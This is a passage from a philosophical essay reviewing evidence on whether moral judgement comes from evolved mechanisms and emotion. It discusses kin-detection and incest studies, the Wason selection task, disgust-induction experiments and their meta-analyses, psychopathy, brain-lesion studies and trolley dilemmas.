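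Thirteen of the students had only step or adoptive siblings of the opposite sex. They knew these siblings were not blood relatives, yet the correlation between years of living together and condemnation was 0.61. Knowing the facts apparently did not switch off the response, as we would expect if an encapsulated mechanism produced it. But thirteen is a very small sample, and the correlation could easily have been much lower in another thirteen students.

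In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) then studied more than 600 participants to investigate how the mechanism works. They proposed that the mind keeps a kinship index for each familiar person, a numerical estimate of how closely related that person is. An older child who sees their mother caring for a newborn has excellent evidence that the baby is a sibling. Younger children cannot have seen their older siblings as newborns, so they must rely on how long they have lived together. If the mechanism works this way, the length of time living together should matter only to people who lack the newborn cue.

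The correlations between years of living together and each outcome were close to this prediction:

| Outcome | Without the newborn cue | With the newborn cue |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Condemning sibling incest by others | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust at sexual contact with the sibling (ranked against other acts) | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust at sexual contact with the sibling (rated, men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

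The researchers measured helping by how many favours people had done for the sibling in the past month and how willing they were to donate a kidney. Doing favours and feeling disgust have little in common, so it is impressive that both follow the same pattern. A strict upbringing would not explain why years of living together matter so much more for younger siblings than for older ones.

The moral result is the least certain of the four. It rests on 47 people without the newborn cue and 27 with it, and the test of whether the cue changes the effect of living together was statistically significant for the other outcomes but not for condemnation. Years spent with a sibling also predicted condemnation of sex between a mother and son. Lieberman and colleagues think this is because people who lived longer with their siblings had usually lived longer with their mothers too. They may be right, but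 it would be good to see the moral result repeated in a larger sample.

*Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* reports almost the opposite pattern. Years of living with a same-sex sibling predicted disgust and moral judgement, and years with an opposite-sex sibling did not. The study had too little data to explain the difference, but the result fits poorly with a theory in which the opposite-sex sibling is the one who matters.

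If the kinship index is real, selection built a mechanism for recognizing kin, and that mechanism affects at least one moral judgement. That does not make it a mechanism *for* moral judgement. Lieberman and colleagues predicted the effect on condemnation only "as a by-product". The earlier study suggests that most of the condemnation has other causes. Students who had never lived with their opposite-sex siblings ranked sibling incest only about two places lower than students who had, and still put it around the middle of the list.

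The aversion differs from the taboo in two ways. The first, the representation problem, is that people are averse to sex with those they grew up with, whereas the taboo forbids sex between siblings, including those who met as adults. The second, the moralization problem, is that the aversion concerns one's own behaviour, whereas the taboo applies to everybody. Plenty of people find oysters disgusting without thinking it wrong for others to eat them. Cofnas argues that the same two problems could undermine many other evolutionary explanations of moral norms, and that biology constrains the cultural evolution of morality less tightly than some evolutionary psychologists believe.

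One possible answer to the moralization problem is that incest between two of a person's relatives also reduces that person's inclusive fitness, as Antfolk, Lieberman and Santtila (2012) point out in *Fitness Costs Predict Inbreeding Aversion Irrespective of Self-Involvement*. Selection could therefore favour interfering in the family, but the students in the 2003 study were condemning strangers. Lieberman and colleagues suggested at the time that ancestral groups were so small that most of the people anyone could influence were kin. They also suggested that empathy might be responsible, since people feel disgust when they watch someone else eat something foul. If empathy is responsible, disgust and imagination are enough to produce the condemnation without a moral mechanism.

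### Catching cheaters

The other well-known case began with a logic puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. There is no need to turn over the 4, because the rule does not say that even numbers need vowels. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, five of the first 128 students to try the puzzle got it right, and 46% chose A and 4. About 10% of people usually solve abstract versions like this one.

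People do far better when the rule states an obligation. *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995) describes a version in which the participant plays a police officer checking that anyone who drinks beer is over 19. The cards show a beer, a Coke, a 16-year-old and a 22-year-old. Most people correctly check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink, although the logical form of the rule has hardly changed.

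Familiarity does not explain the improvement, because people often fail with familiar rules about matters of fact and succeed with obligations they have never heard of. Leda Cosmides made up a tribe whose men want to eat cassava root, an aphrodisiac, but may eat it only if they have a facial tattoo. Most participants correctly picked the man eating cassava root and the man with no tattoo.

Cosmides explained this with a theory of social contracts. In a social contract, a person may take a benefit only after meeting a requirement, and a cheater takes the benefit without meeting it. Cooperation would not have lasted if people had been unable to spot cheaters, so Cosmides proposed that selection built a mechanism to spot them. On this account, people solve the cassava puzzle by looking for cheaters and have no general ability to solve problems of that logical form.

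Sperber and colleagues think that in both versions, most people understand the rule as they would any other remark and choose the cards that seem relevant to it, without reasoning about the cards. A rule about vowels and even numbers brings those to mind, so people choose A and 4, whereas a rule about beer and age brings underage drinkers to mind, so they choose the beer and the 16-year-old. If this is right, a version without cheaters should also have a high success rate if it makes exceptions to the rule easy to picture and worth knowing about.

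*Does the selection task detect cheater detection?* (Sperber and Girotto, 2002) describes two versions of a puzzle, neither of which is about people taking a benefit they have not earned. In the first, a prince who has abolished most of his country's welfare state boasts that if a person there is of working age, they have a job. A journalist wants to check this against four cards, each recording one citizen's age and whether they work. The possible exceptions are unemployed people, who are easy to imagine and are what the journalist hopes to find. In this version, 70% of participants chose the right cards. When the prince said instead that people over 65 have no job, only 25% did.

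Another experiment tested one rule in two contexts. The rule was that anyone who travels to East Africa must have a cholera vaccination. When participants had to check whether a travel agency's clients had obeyed it, 62% chose the right cards. When they heard that the rule was no longer in force and had to check whether misinformed clients had obeyed it anyway, only 15% chose those cards, and 71% chose the cards for travellers to East Africa and vaccinated people.

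Cosmides and Tooby, with Laurence Fiddick, replied that a specialized mechanism should take over from a more general one when both respond to the same problem. Relevance could then explain the prince's boast while cheater detection explains the cassava puzzle. This is possible, but people's success on the cassava puzzle is not evidence for a cheater detector if relevance alone would also lead them to the right cards. Sperber and Girotto conclude that Cosmides's hypothesis "has in fact not yet been tested". They don't object to modules in general, and think an evolved module lets people understand each other's remarks.

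Another explanation doesn't require a cheater detector either. In *The Wason Selection Task*, Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017) analysed hundreds of experiments with the puzzle. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) describes their later theory, which they tested on 228 experiments. Under this theory, intuition leads people to choose cards that match the rule, and deliberation leads them to choose possible counterexamples.

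*Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes the theory as one in which people detect a cheater and evaluate the cheater negatively, but the card puzzle measures only detection. Participants choose cards but are not asked whether eating cassava root without a tattoo is wrong. Even a successful test would therefore leave the negative evaluation untested, because people can detect cheating without condemning it. A ticket inspector, for example, can find the passengers without tickets and think no worse of them.

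### What selection could have favoured

The explanations so far rest on two standard theories of how helping others can evolve. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the theory of kin selection in 1964. Hamilton's rule says that selection favours helping a relative when

rb > c

Here c is the reproductive cost to the helper and b is the reproductive benefit to the relative. The relatedness, r, is the probability that the relative shares a given gene with the helper through common descent, which is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose a woman could use some food to raise one more child, but gives it to her full sister, who uses it to raise three more. Then rb is 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so selection favours the gift. If the recipient is a half-sister, rb is 0.75 and selection works against the gift.

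The rule describes which traits spread, and people need not have it in mind. *The Evolution of Moral Cognition* (Cosmides, Andres Guzman and Tooby, 2019) makes this point about mothers, who care for their children because they love them, not because they want to spread their genes. The kinship index, if it exists, would be the mind's rough substitute for r.

Kin selection does not explain why people help unrelated people. According to the theory of reciprocity, such help can benefit the helper if the other person later returns the favour, which is why it would be useful to notice cheats. When people can choose their partners, cooperation between two people can survive without punishment, because cheats lose partners to fairer people. In a large group, however, cooperation tends to collapse if nobody punishes those who take without contributing.

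According to these theories, natural selection favours different behaviour in different relationships. Friends have to repay favours, but close relatives can go on receiving help without repaying it. Sharing food widely is a good policy when success in hunting depends on luck, but not when it depends on effort. Many societies have praised men for killing rivals from other groups and condemned them for killing members of their own. Cosmides and colleagues therefore conclude that "a single faculty of moral cognition is unlikely to exist".

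So some of the best-known supporters of evolved moral mechanisms reject the most ambitious version of premise 1. A defender of the argument can accept this, because several mechanisms with different rules are less likely than a single mechanism to follow one principle. Cosmides and colleagues themselves say that a single principle or value is unlikely to systematize moral intuitions. But they are hopeful about descriptive formalization. They expect moral diversity to become orderly once researchers understand the systems behind it, just as the different orbits of Earth and Neptune follow from one law of gravitation.

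The inference from different problems to different mechanisms is open to doubt. Someone can learn the rules of chess and poker without a separate evolved mechanism for each. Cosmides and colleagues argue that a general mechanism could not work out which of today's actions will lead to the most descendants in the distant future. That is true, but a child can learn morality without working this out. Parents and friends react within seconds when a child hits someone or refuses to share, and a general learning mechanism could use those reactions.

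Brain research does not settle whether there is a moral module. *Pragmatic Neuroethics* describes evidence that partly separate brain systems underlie judgements about intentional harm, sexual deviance and dishonesty. This fits the view that there are several moral mechanisms, but also the view that there are none. Thinking about an assault might engage systems that respond to pain, and thinking about a sexual offence systems that respond to disgust, without either being specialized for morality. Fodor's mark of fixed neural architecture requires circuits that do only one job, and activity in an area during moral judgement does not show that the area does nothing else.

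Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, propose a specific list of mechanisms. They think that people are born prepared to develop certain moral intuitions, much as people easily learn to fear snakes but hardly ever learn to fear flowers. Each mechanism evolved to respond to one kind of situation and now responds to other things that resemble it:

| Intuition about | Original triggers | Modern triggers | Typical emotions | Related virtues |
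|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering | One's own child in distress | Baby seals, cartoon characters | Compassion | Kindness |
| Hierarchy | Physical size and strength, domination, protection | Bosses, gods | Respect, awe, resentment | Obedience, deference, loyalty |
| Reciprocity | Cheating and cooperation in joint ventures, food sharing | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines | Anger, guilt, gratitude | Fairness, trustworthiness |
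| Purity | Disease, parasites, waste | Taboo ideas such as communism or racism | Disgust | Cleanliness, chastity |

The distinction between original and modern triggers explains how an evolved mechanism could respond to things that did not exist when it evolved. For example, a vending machine that takes a coin and gives nothing back makes people angry because it resembles a person who cheats.

The list itself rests on weaker evidence. Haidt and Joseph compared five books and articles, two on what is universal in human morality, two on how cultures differ and one on other primates. Situations involving suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. They added purity on the basis of their own and others' research. This is a sensible way to find common moral concerns, but it cannot show that those concerns are innate, because societies could share them simply by all having to look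 after children and divide up food.

In *The evolved functions of morality*, the psychologist Kurzban accepts that kin selection explains why people help their relatives, and that the harm of inbreeding explains why they avoid sex with siblings. But he objects that neither theory explains why people judge *others* to be wrong and want them punished. In 2024 a woman in Iran received 74 lashes for failing to cover her hair in public, and it is hard to see what those who condemned her gained. Haidt and Joseph also regard concern about what one person does to another as the hallmark of human morality, but their list mostly covers which situations provoke it.

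Kurzban and Peter DeScioli propose that condemnation helps bystanders choose sides. When two members of a group quarrel, everyone else risks ending up on the losing side. If they all back their friends, the sides will often be evenly matched and the fight will be damaging. If they all turn against whoever broke a known rule, they will be on the same side and reasonably safe. It doesn't matter what the rule forbids, as long as everyone recognizes it. This would explain why people condemn harmless acts, and why their judgements don't depend only on an act's consequences.

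Kurzban allows that the theory may be wrong, and it has trouble explaining the similarities between cultures. If any rule would do, why do so many societies have rules about cheating and so few have rules about which foot to put first through a door? Kurzban suggests that cultural selection weeds out many harmful rules. The intuitions Haidt and Joseph describe could also help explain the similarities, by making some rules easier to adopt than others.

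Cross-cultural evidence has not yet shown which theory is right. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* found that people condemn an act less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority considers it acceptable. The side-taking theory would explain this, since nobody needs to take sides in a distant quarrel. But the researchers consider the pattern consistent with various evolutionary accounts.

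If Kurzban is right, premise 4 is true across societies but doubtful within any one of them. The rules of different societies need not share a principle, because what a rule forbids is partly arbitrary. Within one society, however, bystanders can coordinate only if they apply the rules in the same way, which is easier when the rules are clear and explicit. Selection for taking sides might therefore have made people's judgements within each society *easier* to formalize.

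### Could morality be a by-product?

All these accounts assume that selection favoured something about moral judgement itself. The biologist Ayala (2009), in *What the Biological Sciences Can and Cannot Contribute to Ethics*, denies this. He thinks that selection favoured intelligence, and that anyone as intelligent as humans will inevitably make moral judgements, because they can foresee the consequences of their actions, judge some consequences better than others, and choose between courses of action.

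Ayala argues that the capacity for moral judgement comes from human biology, while the norms people use come mainly from culture, just as biology gives humans the capacity for language but does not determine whether they speak Spanish or Chinese. This makes it easy to explain why moral codes vary, but it is less clear that intelligence explains the capacity. Ayala defines moral behaviour as taking the effects on others into account "in a sympathetic way", and sympathy is not a form of intelligence. A clever person might foresee that a lie will ruin a neighbour, approve of that outcome, and tell the lie.

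In *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, Fu (2023) argues that people acquire morality through general learning processes that also perform other tasks. On this view, moral judgement is open to information from the rest of the mind rather than encapsulated. Part of Fu's evidence is that large language models can engage in moral cognition without having evolved a moral faculty. These models show that a general learning system can produce moral verdicts, but they are weaker evidence about humans, because they learned from text written by people whose own judgements may have come from specialized mechanisms.

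The philosopher Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, agrees that morality is a by-product, but thinks that it consists of emotions. In his view, someone who believes an act is wrong is disposed to feel guilt or shame at doing it and anger or a similar emotion when others do it. Prinz denies that we have an innate mechanism dedicated to such attitudes. He compares morality to two tricks that animals can perform but did not evolve to perform. B. F. Skinner taught pigeons to play toy pianos, using their general ability to learn from rewards. Fleas in a circus seem to play catch because the trainer coats the ball in a chemical they dislike, and an instinct that evolved for something else makes each flea knock it away towards another.

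Prinz mainly argues against the idea that some moral rules are innate because they are universal. People everywhere have fire and clothing too, he points out, and nobody thinks those are innate. He also doubts that any moral rule with definite content is universal. A ban on harming the innocent looks like the best candidate, but among the Ilongot of the Philippines a boy became a man by taking the head of an innocent person from another village. In some groups in the New Guinea highlands, homicide accounted for 20% to 35% of recorded male deaths. Prinz concludes that all societies share at most the rule "Harm when and only when the pros outweigh the cons", which is empty because any other verb could replace "harm".

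That last step goes too far, because if people everywhere demanded a reason for hitting someone but not for whistling, they would share a rule about harm even if they disagreed about which reasons were good enough. Prinz could reply that this rule need not be innate either. People naturally like company and dislike seeing their friends hurt, and a society that let its members attack each other at will would not last long. Every society could therefore develop rules against harm without a mechanism that evolved to produce them.

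If Prinz is right, the argument that morality resists formalization would lose premise 1 but could still survive. Premise 4 might become more plausible, as it does on Stich's kludge view. The argument would then depend much more on premise 2, because without a moral module, only the emotions would connect moral judgement with evolution.

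## Does emotion produce moral judgement?

According to premise 2, the output of the moral mechanism is feeling. Hardly anyone doubts that feeling has something to do with moral judgement, but this could mean at least four things:

- Emotion *accompanies* moral judgement: people who judge an act wrong also tend to feel something about it.
- Emotion *amplifies* moral judgement: a feeling makes an act that people already condemn seem worse.
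- Emotion *causes* moral judgement: the feeling is enough to create a verdict, or there would be no verdict without it.
- Emotion *constitutes* moral judgement: the judgement is the feeling, or a disposition to have it.

Researchers can show that emotion accompanies moral judgement just by measuring both, but they would get the same result if the judgement came first, as when someone works out that a friend has cheated them and then gets angry. It is harder to show that emotion amplifies judgement, because an experimenter has to change the feeling without changing the facts of the case. To show that emotion causes moral judgement, an experimenter could add a feeling and see whether people condemn an innocent act, or find people who have lost the feeling and see whether they have also stopped making the judgement.

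An experiment showing that emotion causes moral judgement could not establish that emotion constitutes it, since a cause is usually different from its effect. But the claim that emotion constitutes moral judgement would be false if someone could sincerely judge an act wrong without any tendency to feel anything about it. Prinz's version of that claim requires only a disposition to feel guilt or anger in the right circumstances, so a person who calmly says that tax fraud is wrong is not a counterexample.

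### Feelings that go with condemnation

Much of the research is about disgust. People usually get angry because they think someone has done something wrong, but they can be disgusted by rotten food without blaming anyone. This makes disgust a cleaner test of what a feeling does by itself, as Landy and Goodwin (2015) explain in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*

There is some evidence that wrongdoing disgusts people. After reading about a moral violation, they are more likely to complete "REVOL_ING" as "revolting" than as "revolving", and more likely to choose a cleaning product as a free gift. People who receive an unfair offer in an economic game make the face they would make at a foul taste. However, Landy and Goodwin note that in everyday speech "disgusted" often means "angry", and that the face may be a deliberate signal of disapproval.

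*On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* reports that all the negative emotions in one study were associated with judgements of immorality, anger most strongly. The link between immorality and disgust largely disappeared when the researchers used cases that separated immorality from exposure to germs, such as a nurse changing an elderly patient's soiled sheets, which is disgusting but good.

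People who are easily disgusted tend to be harsher moral judges. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) combined 512 estimates, with 72,443 participants, and found an average correlation of 0.23, which means that disgust sensitivity accounts for about 5% of the variation in moral judgement. Some of this correlation could arise because strict people pay more attention to body odour and dog mess, and so feel disgusted more often. *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* reports that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts moral judgements, and that disgust sensitivity predicts judgements unrelated to right and wrong, so perhaps some people just react strongly to everything. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* adds that there is very little evidence that a lasting tendency to feel an emotion affects moral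 judgement in the same way as a passing episode of it.

### Adding disgust to a judgement

Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, hypnotized people to feel "a brief pang of disgust" whenever they read one ordinary word, either "take" or "often", and to forget the instruction. They then had them read six stories and rate how wrong the act in each was, from 0 to 100. Each story had two versions with the same meaning but a different trigger word. For example, a congressman either "will take bribes" or "is often bribed". The 45 people who had forgotten the instruction rated the acts as more wrong when the story contained their word (73.9 on average) than when it did not (64.7). The hypnosis seems to have worked, because when assistants invited everyone to take a cookie, people whose word was "take" took less than half as many as the others.

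In a second experiment, with 63 people, the difference was smaller (73.4 against 69.6). Wheatley and Haidt also added a story about Dan, a student who picks discussion topics that will interest both professors and students. Dan's average wrongness rating rose from 2.7 to 14.0 when the story contained the participant's word. One participant explained, "It just seems like he's up to something."

Dan's story became famous because it seems to show disgust creating a moral judgement out of nothing. In *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?* (2014), the philosopher Joshua May replies that 14 out of 100 is close to "not at all morally wrong", and that only two of the 63 participants seem to have given Dan a high rating. Disgust made a statistically significant difference to the wrongness ratings of only two of the six stories in the first experiment, and only to Dan's in the second. The participants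 were also unusually easy to hypnotize, so other people might react differently.

Disgust also seems to be a poor guide to how wrong people think an act is, based on Wheatley and Haidt's figures. When the stories did not contain their word, participants in the first experiment rated a man who ate his dead dog as far more disgusting than a shoplifter (84 versus 20), but slightly less wrong (66 versus 68). Something other than disgust must explain why they condemned the shoplifter.

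Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues induced disgust without hypnosis in *Disgust as Embodied Moral Judgment* (2008), using a foul-smelling spray, a filthy desk, the memory of a disgusting experience, and a film scene in which a man searches a revolting toilet. The spray lowered the average rating from 3.75 to about 3.2 on a seven-point scale where lower numbers meant stronger condemnation. In the other three experiments, only people who pay close attention to their own bodies judged more harshly. May compares these shifts with an experiment in which people judged an act about one point less wrong on a ten-point scale when the story was easier to read than the ones before it.

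Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments on disgust and moral judgement, 19 of them unpublished. The average effect of disgust was d = 0.11, which means that the average ratings of the two groups being compared differed by 0.11 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much individual ratings vary. If it is 20 points on a 100-point scale, the difference is about two points.

Even this small effect may not be real. The average was 0.17 in the published experiments but 0.03 in the unpublished ones. Small published studies also had suspiciously large effects, as you would expect if small studies that found no effect tended to stay unpublished. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for this statistically, the effect was −0.01. They also point out that a student who has to work at a greasy desk may disapprove of the experimenter and might carry that disapproval over to the people in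 the stories.

Disgusting tastes and smells had the largest effects in the analysis. Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) gave 57 students a bitter drink, fruit punch or water. Those who drank the bitter liquid judged the same kinds of acts much more harshly than those who drank water (d = 1.09). Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 participants. People found the bitter drink disgusting, but their average wrongness ratings were 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after fruit punch. Since ratings were highest after the fruit punch, which people found pleasant, disgust can't explain why they were higher after the bitter drink than after water.

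More recently, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scents of right and wrong*, had 36 students judge the same six stories three times, while smelling fish, strawberry or plain water. The students condemned harmful acts, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, more severely with the fishy smell than with strawberry. But the smell made no difference to how they judged impure acts, such as drinking urine. If Haidt is right that disgust underlies concerns about purity, it should matter most for these acts. The sample was small, and students who judged the same stories with a different smell each time may have guessed the experiment's purpose.

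Other unpleasant feelings have inconsistent effects. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) found that people with a hand in ice water judged offences more severely than people with a hand in imitation vomit. This suggests that any discomfort might make moral judgements more severe. But in *Moral judgement under induced anxiety*, Cheng, Wu and Cui (2025) found that immoral acts felt less unpleasant to people made anxious by the threat of electric shocks.

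The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* cites an Israeli study in which parole boards were more lenient just after meals, so hunger may seem to affect verdicts. Critics replied that prisoners without lawyers, who are less likely to get parole anyway, usually had their hearings last before a break.

Most of these experiments are about acts that people already condemn, so they test whether disgust amplifies condemnation. Landy and Goodwin found only 13 experiments that asked about innocent acts, like Dan's choice of topics. The average effect in those experiments was 0.21, and again it was larger in published studies than in unpublished ones. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* describes two later experiments, with 87 and 510 participants. They provided substantial evidence that disgust affects neither judgements of neutral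 acts nor judgements of wrong ones.

A feeling unrelated to the act being judged, such as disgust at a bad smell, therefore has little or no effect on moral judgement. This seriously weakens arguments that rely on the disgust experiments, but it doesn't show that emotion is unimportant. People who condemn torture are usually horrified by the torture itself, and an experimenter can't easily add or remove that horror without changing the story people are judging. Landy and Goodwin accept that such reactions could largely determine moral judgement.

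### People with unusual emotions

Researchers can also test whether emotion causes moral judgement by studying people whose emotions are weak or missing. Psychopaths feel little guilt or sympathy, so if moral judgement requires these feelings, they should be bad at it. In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995), the psychologist James Blair tested ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals on a distinction that children learn early. Most people think that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class is wrong only because there is a rule against it. The psychopaths did not make this distinction, and they mentioned the welfare of victims less often than the others did.

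These psychopaths treated talking in class like hitting, and said it would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. People without moral feelings might be expected to make the opposite mistake and treat hitting as a mere breach of the rules. Blair suggested that the psychopaths hoped to be released and wanted to show how much they respected rules. If so, their answers may reflect what they wanted the staff to believe more than what they thought.

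In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl told 109 prisoners that half the acts on a list were wrong regardless of any rules, and asked them to identify those acts. Prisoners could therefore no longer make a good impression by condemning everything equally. Those with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse than the others, although some components of the score predicted performance, as did IQ.

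Psychopaths therefore seem to know what other people consider wrong. But someone can pass this test without condemning anything, just as an atheist can say which foods are kosher. A philosopher who thinks that emotion constitutes moral judgement can say that psychopaths only repeat other people's verdicts. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because no psychopath could be a counterexample unless there is some way to recognize a sincere moral judgement other than by the emotion behind it.

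Brain injuries in adults provide better evidence, because the patients had usually learned to make moral judgements in the normal way before they were injured. In *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements* (2007), Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues studied six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. The patients had weak bodily responses to upsetting pictures and showed little guilt or embarrassment. The researchers compared the six patients' moral judgements with those of 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people.

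The six patients were more likely than the others to approve of directly harming one person to save several, as in a story where someone must smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding and killing a group of people in hiding. This suggests that a strong aversion normally keeps people from approving, and that the patients lacked it.

The patients' ordinary judgements matter as much as this finding, which made the study famous. They agreed with everyone else that it is wrong to abandon a baby just to avoid the burden of looking after it, and they gave normal answers about less direct harms, such as the one in the switch case. The damage that dulled their emotions affected only judgements in which a strong aversion competes with a large benefit. If emotion caused every moral judgement, the damage should have affected moral judgements in general.

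Six patients is a small sample, and they had not lost all emotion. May regards evidence from brain damage as only suggestive, because the areas involved are complex and only partly associated with emotion. Such patients may even be more emotional than other people in certain situations. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can reject the proposal, which leaves both with nothing. Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that patients with this kind of damage rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, which looks more like anger than calculation.

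The patients might also have been relying on what they learned before their injuries. In 2014, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues reported that adults who suffered similar damage in childhood are more willing to approve of harming others for their own benefit. Emotion may therefore be necessary for learning morality but not for each later judgement, much as someone who goes deaf as an adult can still speak.

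### The trolley cases

Greene's dual-process theory holds that emotion causes some moral judgements but not others. It generalizes his idea that a strong feeling makes people reject pushing the stranger off the footbridge, but not hitting the switch. According to the theory, an automatic emotional response leads people to make deontological judgements, which forbid certain acts even when those acts would have better consequences. Slower, controlled reasoning leads them to make utilitarian judgements, so people have to override what they feel to approve of pushing.

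Greene and colleagues published the first imaging evidence in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001). In each of two experiments, they scanned nine people considering 60 dilemmas. "Personal" dilemmas, such as the footbridge, produced more activity than "impersonal" ones, such as the switch, in several areas that earlier research had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. People also took longer to approve of personal harms than to reject them, as one would expect if they had to overcome a feeling first.

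Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2009 and found that the difference in timing came from a few dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly rejected an obviously unjustified harm. Without these dilemmas, the difference disappeared.

The scans are weak evidence of emotion, because most brain areas are involved in more than one activity. Suppose that an area is active in 80% of tasks that involve emotion and 40% of tasks that do not. Suppose also that, before the scan, there is a 50% chance that judging the footbridge case involves emotion. If the area turns out to be active, the probability rises to only about 67%:

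(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

This is a problem for Greene's study because the medial prefrontal cortex, for example, is also active when people remember their own past or work out what someone else is thinking. The footbridge case could easily make people think about the stranger's mind as well as upset them.

Dilemmas are also unusual moral problems. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) combined 50 imaging articles to compare dilemmas with simpler moral tasks, such as judging someone who kills for money. The simpler tasks produced more activity in areas associated with feelings and values, including the left ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Dilemmas produced more activity in areas associated with conflict and with thinking about other minds. Emotion may play a larger part in everyday moral judgement than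 in the dilemmas philosophers discuss.

But the two sets of tasks differed in other ways. All the dilemmas were about something bad, while many of the simpler tasks were about good deeds. Koenigs's patients also judged simple transgressions normally despite damage to their ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Activity in that area during a judgement therefore does not mean that the verdict depends on it.

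The evidence for the pattern of verdicts that Greene set out to explain is much stronger than the imaging evidence. In *Situational Factors Shape Moral Judgements in the Trolley Dilemma*, Bence Bago and colleagues (2022) tested 27,502 people in 45 countries. They compared cases in which someone pushes the victim with cases in which someone causes the same death without muscular force, for example by opening a trapdoor with a switch. In the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries, people disapproved more of the death when it involved muscular force. In Western countries, force also mattered more when the death was a means of saving other people than when it was a side effect, but the evidence for this elsewhere was inconclusive.

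Bago and colleagues recorded people's verdicts but not their feelings, so their results don't show that emotion produced those verdicts. People would give the same verdicts if they unconsciously followed a rule against using direct force on others, and any horror they felt might come afterwards.

It is also unclear which features of the cases people respond to. *Bitterness and Food Rejection* lists several that researchers have studied, such as how the story describes the victim and whether the person who acts is on the trolley or a bystander. The order in which people see the cases matters too. Someone who refuses to push may just prefer to do nothing, since in the usual dilemmas doing nothing also obeys the rule against killing.

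Bertram Gawronski and colleagues (2017) separated aversion to killing from a preference for doing nothing by adding dilemmas in which a moral rule requires action. They found that time pressure made people more inclined to do nothing, but found no evidence that it made them more averse to killing. This fits poorly with dual-process theory, which implies that people in a hurry should rely more on their automatic aversion because they have less time to calculate.

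In *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019), Bago and De Neys asked people to answer moral dilemmas immediately, while remembering a visual pattern, and then again with as much time as they liked. Most people whose final answer was utilitarian had already given that answer the first time. The judgement that one should save the greater number can evidently be intuitive too. Dual-process theory may still be right that a feeling makes people reject pushing a man off a footbridge to save others, but people who approve don't usually seem to need slow reasoning to overcome that feeling.

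### Emotions that depend on beliefs

Of the four claims, only one has solid support, which is that emotion accompanies moral judgement, and the support is stronger for anger than for disgust. Feelings unrelated to the act amplify moral judgement slightly, if at all. Koenigs's patients provide some evidence that feelings about the act itself can change a verdict in hard cases, but their normal answers in other cases make it unlikely that emotion causes every verdict. Those answers also make it less plausible that emotion constitutes moral judgement, although Prinz could reply that the patients still had some disposition to feel guilt or anger.

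All four claims treat emotion as separate from thought, and many philosophers and psychologists reject this separation. Suppose a man on a crowded train steps hard on a woman's foot. She is furious until she sees that somebody pushed him. Her foot hurts as much as before, but her anger fades because it depended on a belief about what he meant to do. Psychologists call this kind of evaluation an appraisal, and appraisal theories hold that it is either part of an emotion or its normal cause. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum goes further in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), arguing that emotions are themselves judgements about what matters to the person who has them.

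The implication depends on the content of the appraisal. If the woman's appraisal is only that he did it on purpose, her anger may still turn this fact into a moral verdict, though evidence about the fact can change the anger. If her appraisal is that he *wronged* her, then explaining her moral judgement by her anger is circular, because the anger already contains the judgement.

Beliefs can also predict verdicts better than feelings do. Landy and Goodwin describe a study in which people considered dilemmas where someone could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. Participants' beliefs about which choice would do the least harm predicted their verdicts better than their levels of disgust and sympathy did.

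Some emotions depend less on beliefs than anger does. *Bitterness and Food Rejection* compares disgust with the aversion to bitter tastes, which helps protect animals from poison. People may refuse food because they believe it is poisonous, but they may also refuse bitter food they know is safe. Disgust can be just as hard to reason away. Many people, for example, would rather not eat soup out of a brand-new bedpan. Experimenters chose disgust because it involves so little thought, but that also makes it a poor example of moral emotions in general, because guilt and indignation are much more like the woman's anger on the train.

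Haidt has also moved away from a simple contrast between emotion and reason. May notes that in later work with Fredrik Bjorklund, Haidt instead contrasts two kinds of cognition and says that neither is always part of an emotional response.

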